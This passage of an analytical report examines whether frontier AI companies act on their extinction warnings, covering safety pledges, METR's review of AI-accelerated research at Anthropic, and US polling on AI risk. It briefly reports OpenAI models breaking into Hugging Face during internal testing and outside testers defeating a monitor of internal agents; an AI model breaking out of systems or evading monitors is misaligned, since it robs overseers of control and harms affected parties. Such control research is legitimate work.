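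An agreement to slow down would be easier to defend in court if the government had approved it. But a company that never meant to slow down can also use the threat of lawsuits as a respectable excuse.

### What had come of it by December 2026

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", which means the companies can break it without breaking the law. They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils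 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

The accord took up Amodei's idea of outside evaluators, but Basu mentions no limit on the pace of development. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

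The companies kept discussing how to slow down. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's employees three proposals that the industry had considered, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The article stressed how hard it would be to get all the frontier developers to agree. They would need to decide what to limit, such as the computing power used in training or the capabilities of the finished model, and each choice would hurt some companies more than others.

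By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't limit what either country builds. Amodei now proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and control the overall pace of frontier AI development. He wrote that Anthropic had taken voluntary first steps towards these principles. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thought such AI could be built safely.

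The companies had therefore made some progress on letting outsiders check their work, but had announced no binding limit on their speed.

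## Whether the companies have acted as their warnings imply

If a company's leaders believe AI could kill everyone, the company should behave differently from one whose leaders only say so. People disagree about what the difference would be, so they can also disagree about whether the same conduct is cautious or hypocritical.

### What a worried company would do

In July 2023, when OpenAI had just set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence, Shapira argued in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that a company that believed its own warnings would stop. Someone who accepts the race argument would disagree and say that moving fast can be the cautious choice, because a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one.

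A company that did not believe its own warning would also build quickly, to make money. A company's speed is therefore weak evidence of what it believes, but some other kinds of conduct are stronger evidence.

| Conduct | Believes the warning, rejects the race argument | Believes both | Does not believe the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds frontier models quickly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spends heavily on controlling future systems | Yes | Yes | Only if it pays |
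| Keeps a costly safety promise when rivals catch up | Yes | Perhaps | Only if breaking it costs more |
| Shows outsiders unwelcome evidence | Yes | Yes, unless it would help rivals go faster | Only under pressure |

The exception in the last row is awkward, because a company could use it to hide almost anything embarrassing.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The company warned that superintelligence could pose an existential risk and said it had no way to control such a system. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or computing power, is one of an AI company's scarcest and most expensive resources. Leike wrote that 20 per cent was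 "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because "to date" limited it to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that fifth would be about 7 per cent of the total after one year, 2 per cent after two and less than 1 per cent after three. If OpenAI meant to spread it evenly over the four years, the share would have been only 5 per cent at the start.

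The team apparently did not get even that much. Half a dozen people familiar with its work anonymously told *Fortune* (2024) that OpenAI never allocated it the promised compute. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into its four-year task.

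OpenAI got good publicity from making the promise and would have had to give up chips only if it kept it. Its leaders may still have feared superintelligence and decided that the chips would do more good keeping OpenAI ahead. But the race argument justifies being ahead partly because it allows a company to do safety research, so a company that deprives that research of resources to stay ahead loses much of its justification for racing.

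ArcaMax reported that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement in 2024. This is weaker evidence, since a company can change the wording of its mission statement without changing what it does.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made a promise that could have cost it far more. The first version of its responsible scaling policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

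A pause would have let rivals overtake Anthropic while it worked on its safeguards. By the autumn of 2026 the company was selling about $17 billion of AI a quarter. If a three-month pause had reduced one quarter's sales by a tenth, it would have cost $1.7 billion, and lost customers might not have come back.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Under the old policy, according to Semafor, Anthropic would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

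Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself. It also adds regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review, and a published plan for safety work. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development if it judges that it has a significant lead and that the danger is serious enough.

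There is a reasonable case for the change. If only the most careful company has promised to stop, its promise could leave less careful companies to lead AI development. Anthropic also changed the policy openly, which is better than keeping a promise it no longer meant to honour. The original version still achieved something, since GovAI credits the companies' safety policies with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

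But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Pausing puts a company at a disadvantage only when others are racing, so the promise to pause was supposed to hold under strong competition. In the *Odyssey*, the source of the board member's metaphor, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens, so untying him once they start singing defeats the purpose.

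Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to ordinary harms, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

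Anthropic also revises the policy often. Three more versions took effect between early April and late May 2026, and another followed in July. Most revisions may be minor, but the public can hardly hold a company to a text that changes every month or two.

The decision brought Anthropic closer to its rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI had already allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

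### Delayed and restricted releases

Companies have sometimes held back finished models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. The company released the model in stages, ending with the full version that November. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it lost little revenue by waiting, and the delay brought it a great deal of attention.

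Anthropic's six-month delay of the first Claude probably cost much more. In April 2026 the company restricted another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their systems. The company gave up general sales of the model, but calling a model "too dangerous to release" is also memorable advertising. The danger was cyberattacks, which a company could take seriously without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

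A restricted release protects the public from people who would misuse a model. It protects much less against loss of control, because the company can keep using the model, including to help build the next one. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested internally at the time. METR had warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before companies release them.

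### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute had eight independent experts grade eight companies for the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The experts used American school grades, from A to F, in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They based the grades on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Overall grade |
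|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

The area most relevant to the warnings was existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling the very powerful systems it is trying to build. No company scored higher than a D, not even those whose leaders talk about extinction most.

The grades depend on judgement and reward companies for publishing documents, which is easier than following them. They also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Still, the companies that warn most clearly got better overall grades than Meta, whose leaders mostly dismiss the danger. The exception is xAI, which got the same grade as Meta despite Musk's warnings.

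### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR saw more of Anthropic's internal work than reviewers who rely on public documents can. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because Amodei and others fear this process could escape human control. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

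Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many tests into one score.

| Estimate | Speed relative to before |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1–2.9 |
| Index, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
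| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the gains may not carry over fully to messier work.

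Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through both more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total from two units to four.

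Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple formula Cotra uses, they matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, tripling the output therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for four to nine times, then raises the figure to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as research speeds up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster, though METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and warns that handing over all of it might increase the risk of losing control over them. If Cotra is roughly right, Anthropic is already well into this process.

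### What Anthropic disclosed and what it redacted

METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February report on this risk and concluded in May 2026 that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey whose small sample and vague questions were little help in judging the overall risk.

The August report raised a different problem. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

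In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

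Anthropic's public sentence may have been true, but it understated both the acceleration and the company's own doubts. This gives little support to the theory that Anthropic exaggerates to advertise its technology, since a company doing that would have overstated the acceleration. But it also fits poorly with Amodei's warnings, because only weeks later he was telling the whole industry that AI had begun to advance drastically faster. A company that wanted people to take that danger seriously had good reason to tell them how close it was to its own threshold. Anthropic did say on 10 November that it had met the threshold, after METR's findings were public and nine days before its shares began trading.

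Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

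Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a company that feared a race would not want to publish instructions for speeding it up. But a company that only wanted to protect its profits would also keep them private. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR has interests too. It noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

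Even so, Anthropic gave outside investigators access, and they published unwelcome findings about it. METR itself called the access "unprecedented". Mowshowitz praised the company for allowing the investigation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), though he would have preferred fewer redactions.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a signed statement attacking the company. The center had also published the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied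 for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November, and the center's newsletter reported over 1,000 by 24 November.

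The signatories include leaders of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Constantin (*‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026) that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is "the greater good". Some also have business interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on freely shared models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Some signatories don't think AI will cause extinction, so their signatures can't establish that it could.

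The statement's main charge accurately describes what Anthropic has done. Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while trying to be at the front of the field, and it weakened its pledge. "Quietly" is unfair, though, because Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy in a public post and an executive explained it to *Time*. The lobbying charge is less clear. In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, whereas the statement accuses it of seeking self-serving rules. Anthropic helped amend California's SB 1047, but then cautiously supported it.

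Anthropic defends its position as "a calculated bet" and does not deny that it is racing, so the disagreement is over whether the argument for racing is sound.

The signatories single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", though they acknowledge that its rivals are racing too. They accuse it of not acting as it speaks, not of being the most dangerous company. Max Tegmark, who signed, chairs the institute whose reviewers had given Anthropic a C+, as high a grade as any company they examined received, with a D for existential safety. Those grades are consistent with the accusation, because a company can do as well as any of its rivals and still fall short of its own claims.

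### How the companies compare

The table compares the companies' conduct with their leaders' warnings. A company whose leaders never warn of extinction can't be hypocritical about it, however careless it is. Meta is the clearest example.

| Company | Leaders' warnings | Conduct that fits them | Conduct that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | Delayed the first Claude; gave METR internal data | Dropped its promise to pause; understated its acceleration |
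| OpenAI | Strong in 2015 and 2026, milder in between | Let outsiders attack its monitoring of AI agents | Apparently never gave its safety team the promised compute |
| Google DeepMind | Moderate | Publishes a safety framework | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report |
| xAI | Strong | Musk supported SB 1047 | Missed its own deadline for a safety framework |
| Meta | Mostly dismissive | Not applicable | Not applicable |

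OpenAI deserves some credit for its openness to outside testers. An employee of METR and another from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected the working system. METR's list of updates shows seven reviews or tests at Anthropic and three at OpenAI between October 2025 and early November 2026. It shows none at Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta in that period, although other evaluators may have worked with those companies.

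Musk's actions are the hardest to reconcile with his warnings. He registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause. xAI later promised a finished safety framework by May 2025 but did not publish it until August.

A missed deadline looks trivial beside a broken promise to pause, but it may say more about what a company's leaders care about. Keeping it would have cost only some staff time. Suppose a sincere company would miss such a deadline 5 per cent of the time and an insincere one 30 per cent of the time. A listener who started at 50 per cent should then lower the probability that the company is sincere to 14 per cent:

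0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 0.14

In the earlier example, the estimate for a company that failed to take a very expensive step fell only to 42 per cent. These figures are illustrative. A disorganised company might also miss deadlines on subjects it cares about.

### Costly acts and hidden ones

The delay of the first Claude was probably the greatest sacrifice among the companies' known acts of restraint. Anthropic was small at the time and had promised nobody a pause. Opening its records to METR was a moderate sacrifice, since it led to public criticism shortly before the company sold shares. The promises to pause and to set aside a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have required a greater sacrifice than either, but only if the companies had carried them out. Making the promises required no sacrifice, however sincerely the companies meant them at the time.

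Outsiders may also underestimate how far the companies have acted on their warnings. An executive might cancel a dangerous experiment without announcing it, or a company might keep a model secret because it is unsafe. Such decisions would be good evidence of sincerity, but outsiders rarely learn of them.

The most useful missing figure is how much computing power each company uses to make AI safer and how much it uses to make AI more capable. METR had planned to check this at Anthropic, but the company dropped that part of the investigation midway, before METR reached a conclusion. OpenAI once publicly promised a specific amount of computing power for safety, but people familiar with the work say it did not deliver. Nobody outside the two companies can currently say whether either devotes 20% or 2% of its computing power to safety.

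## How far the public fears AI and trusts the companies

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, and about three in four have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Very few name AI among the country's most important issues. The share of people who count as afraid depends heavily on the question asked, and ranged from 27 to 73 per cent in polls between October 2025 and September 2026.

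### Polls taken after the September warnings

Politico's poll came closest to measuring belief in the warnings. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, starting the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate, a total of 63 per cent. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. The headline overstates the poll's findings, since people who call a risk moderate are not necessarily terrified of it.

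Two weeks later, on 30 September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a higher figure. In its national poll of adults, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A model could do that without endangering humanity as a whole, so the result is only weak evidence that most Americans fear extinction.

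The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, online and by telephone, from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 per cent thought it too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Permanent loss of control is an existential risk, but respondents may have been thinking of self-driving lorries or automated hiring.

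### How the wording changes the answer

Three earlier polls about the end of humanity had lower results. A Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025 found that 53 per cent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. YouGov (2026) found in spring that 45 per cent were concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". A few weeks later, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

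| Poll | Dates | Respondents | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Americans | AI destroying humanity | 53% likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens, online | AI causing the end of the human race | 45% concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
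| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | Advanced AI destroying humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% concerned |

The pollsters asked different questions, so the figures in the table do not form a single trend. They halve between October and June and then nearly triple by the end of September, but fear itself almost certainly did neither.

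How concerned people are about an event depends on both how likely they think it is and how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can reasonably be very concerned about it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The same person would have told The Argument that extinction was unlikely. YouGov and Quinnipiac should therefore find more fear than The Argument, even among people with identical beliefs.

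Quinnipiac's question also asked people to accept less than YouGov's did. A system could potentially threaten human survival without ending the human race, as nuclear weapons have done since the 1950s. YouGov let people answer "not sure", and 18 per cent did. Leaving them out raises the concerned share from 45 to 54 per cent:

45 / (100 − 18 + 1) = 0.54

(The extra 1 is there because YouGov's rounded figures add up to 101.) The same adjustment barely changes Quinnipiac's figure, because only 2 per cent gave no opinion. This narrows the gap between the two polls from 28 points to 20. The wording, the method and the events of the summer could all have contributed to the remaining gap.

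On Politico's scale of risk, the share of people who see a serious danger is 17 per cent if only "almost certain" counts, 37 per cent if "significant" is included, and 63 per cent if "moderate" is too. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous, because someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity while thinking that it probably won't.

The Yahoo/YouGov and The Argument polls differ by 26 points even though both used the word "likely". Some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean the collapse of civilisation, whereas "extinct" means nobody survives. The Argument also questioned only registered voters. These differences may not explain the whole gap, and part of it may reflect how loosely people hold opinions on a subject they rarely think about.

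Another result supports this. In a separate survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 per cent were concerned. Anyone worried that AI will end the human race should also be worried that a technology will, yet the figure for AI was 4 points higher, though a gap that small could be chance. AI researchers made a similar mistake in the AI Impacts survey.

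Some of the fear of extinction isn't specific to AI. In an early YouGov poll, about half of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 55 per cent chose nuclear war and 34 per cent chose climate change.

### What repeated questions show

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question in the same way, and Our World in Data notes that such data on AI are rare. The best available question is YouGov's, about how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43 per cent of 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023) and 45 per cent in spring 2026.

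The April 2023 poll came eight weeks before the extinction statement, so nearly half of Americans were already concerned before the executives' best-known warning. Three years of further warnings had not raised the share by the following spring. But Musk and others had called for a pause in AI development shortly before the first poll, so it does not show what people thought before any public alarm.

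The share also changed in between. In late 2024, 36 per cent of 1,110 adults surveyed were concerned, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and YouGov later reported that concern had risen since March 2025. Political groups also diverged between 2023 and 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups heard the same executives, so the warnings alone can't explain the difference. President Trump's dismissal of the danger may have reassured some conservatives, although the figures don't test that.

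Quinnipiac offers the clearest comparison across the September warnings, but on a milder question. Quinnipiac University's March survey, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reached 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March. In that survey, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September 53 per cent did. The margin of error in March was 3.3 points. If the September sample was about as large, the margin for the change is

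√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

so a rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely. People could still have become more afraid of extinction, because someone can fear a future superintelligence and find today's AI useful. Quinnipiac's March release reported no question about human survival to compare with September's 73 per cent.

The larger change came earlier, when the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. Other pollsters also found growing unease before September. Fox News reported in December 2025 that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey conducted from 22 to 28 June, found that the share of people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was higher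 than in earlier years. Much of this worry is about work. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025.

An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in September was 64 per cent. Because the polls came from different pollsters, the lower figure does not mean that the warnings made people more relaxed about the pace.

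*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports surveys of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, of whom 1,241 took part both times. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly fell from 42 to 39 per cent, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it rose from 65 to 68 per cent. Both changes could be due to chance. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose quickly, from 49 to 61 per cent, which was too large a change to be chance.

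### Who is afraid

Fear of AI is less partisan than most political subjects. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The parties differ more over the speed of AI development. Labow reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was too fast. Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

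Concern about AI is higher among people who say they know a lot about it. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 50 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The late-2024 survey found a similar pattern for extinction, with 49 per cent concerned among people who said they knew a great deal and 36 per cent overall. Respondents judged their own knowledge, and some may have overrated it.

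Frequent users of AI seem more afraid of extinction. In YouGov's early poll, 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear war, so frequent users were not just more anxious in general.

That result fits one premise of the claim that warnings advertise the product, because people who find AI powerful might both use it more and fear it more. But it does not show that fear led anyone to use AI. Age could also explain part of the pattern, if young adults use AI more than older people and worry about it more. On the broader question of how AI will affect the United States, 29 per cent of heavy users in the Annenberg survey expected a negative effect, compared with 54 per cent of non-users.

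### Distrust without disbelief

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent had not much, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Yet 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, which suggests that people don't judge the danger mainly by whether they trust the executives describing it.

Quinnipiac's release does not report how many people gave both answers, but the totals set a minimum. If 73 per cent are concerned and 74 per cent are distrustful, the two groups must overlap by at least

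73 + 74 − 100 = 47 per cent

Even with the smallest possible overlap between the two groups, 47 per cent of American adults both fear for human survival and distrust the people who run the AI companies. Since 74 per cent distrust those leaders, at least 64 per cent of the distrustful also fear for human survival.

The same arithmetic does not show whether distrust reduces fear somewhat. If everyone who trusted the leaders was concerned, a smaller share of distrustful people would be concerned, though still a majority. Testing this would require comparing the two groups directly, and even then the cause could run either way, since someone might distrust an executive because they think that executive is building something dangerous.

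People also have other reasons to be afraid. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old lorry driver in Minnesota who worried mainly about losing his job but also brought up the film *Terminator*. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), social media, traditional news and science communicators were among Americans' leading sources of information about AI. A person who learned of the danger from a film or a scientist can discount what Altman says about it and still be afraid.

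In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. For the larger group, distrust of the people in charge is part of the fear.

Some of the distrust may have little to do with AI, since people who distrust most institutions would probably distrust AI companies whatever their leaders said. Labow reports that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was dealing with it. Smith (2026) reports similar views of both parties among registered voters in an NBC News poll in March. In that poll, 57 per cent thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent thought the opposite.

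### What people want done

Large majorities want more regulation. In YouGov's spring poll, 75 per cent wanted somewhat or much more regulation of AI. The Annenberg survey found that 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports less lopsided results from summer 2026, with 59 per cent favouring strict regulation and 25 per cent favouring minimal regulation to promote innovation.

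In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81 per cent in the same poll put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14 per cent chose innovation. Rules are easy to support when a question mentions no drawback, and slower development is a very minor one for most respondents. Questions about higher prices or lost investment would be a harder test.

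Support for stopping altogether depends on what else is on offer.

| Poll | Choices | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four, including slowing down | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause, or keep building for the benefits | 48% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove AI safe | Just under two-thirds |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 per cent chose slowing down, and many of them would probably have picked a pause if offered only Politico's two choices. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, made safety the condition for carrying on, a condition few people would want to reject. The CBS poll's conclusion that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it fairly summarises the September results. Amodei and Altman were proposing something close to this, so the public largely agreed with them on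 this point despite its distrust of AI leaders.

The public was less clear about who should decide. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people ranked the companies building the technology fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations.

### Fear without priority

The Argument asked 3,008 voters to name their two most important issues, and 6 per cent included AI. A quarter of the voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as an important issue.

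Voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue. Out of every 100 voters, 27 expected extinction, and 25 of those left AI off their list of top issues, so about 2 included it. Of the 73 who didn't expect extinction, 4 included it. That is about 7 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, though rounding could change both numbers slightly.

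This seems to conflict with AP-NORC's finding that eight in ten thought human control of AI was extremely or very important. The results differ because AP-NORC asked respondents to rate issues rather than choose between them. Respondents can rate every issue as very important, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. When they can list only two issues, they have to leave some out, and they choose others over AI.

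Extinction also ranks low among people's worries about AI. YouGov asked about many possible harms in its spring survey, and the share of people who were *very* concerned varied greatly from harm to harm.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% |
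| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% |
| End of the human race | 18% |

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then change fast. He compares this to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the national right to abortion. Ending that right was already unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The jump in opposition to data centres fits his explanation.

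People who feel helpless could give the same answers. Theusch told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A voter who thinks no politician can prevent a disaster has little reason to put it at the top of a list of political issues. Others may have expected extinction only in the distant future, or ticked "likely" without holding a belief that guides their choices. The Argument's poll can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also took place three months before the September warnings, so AI may have climbed the list since then.

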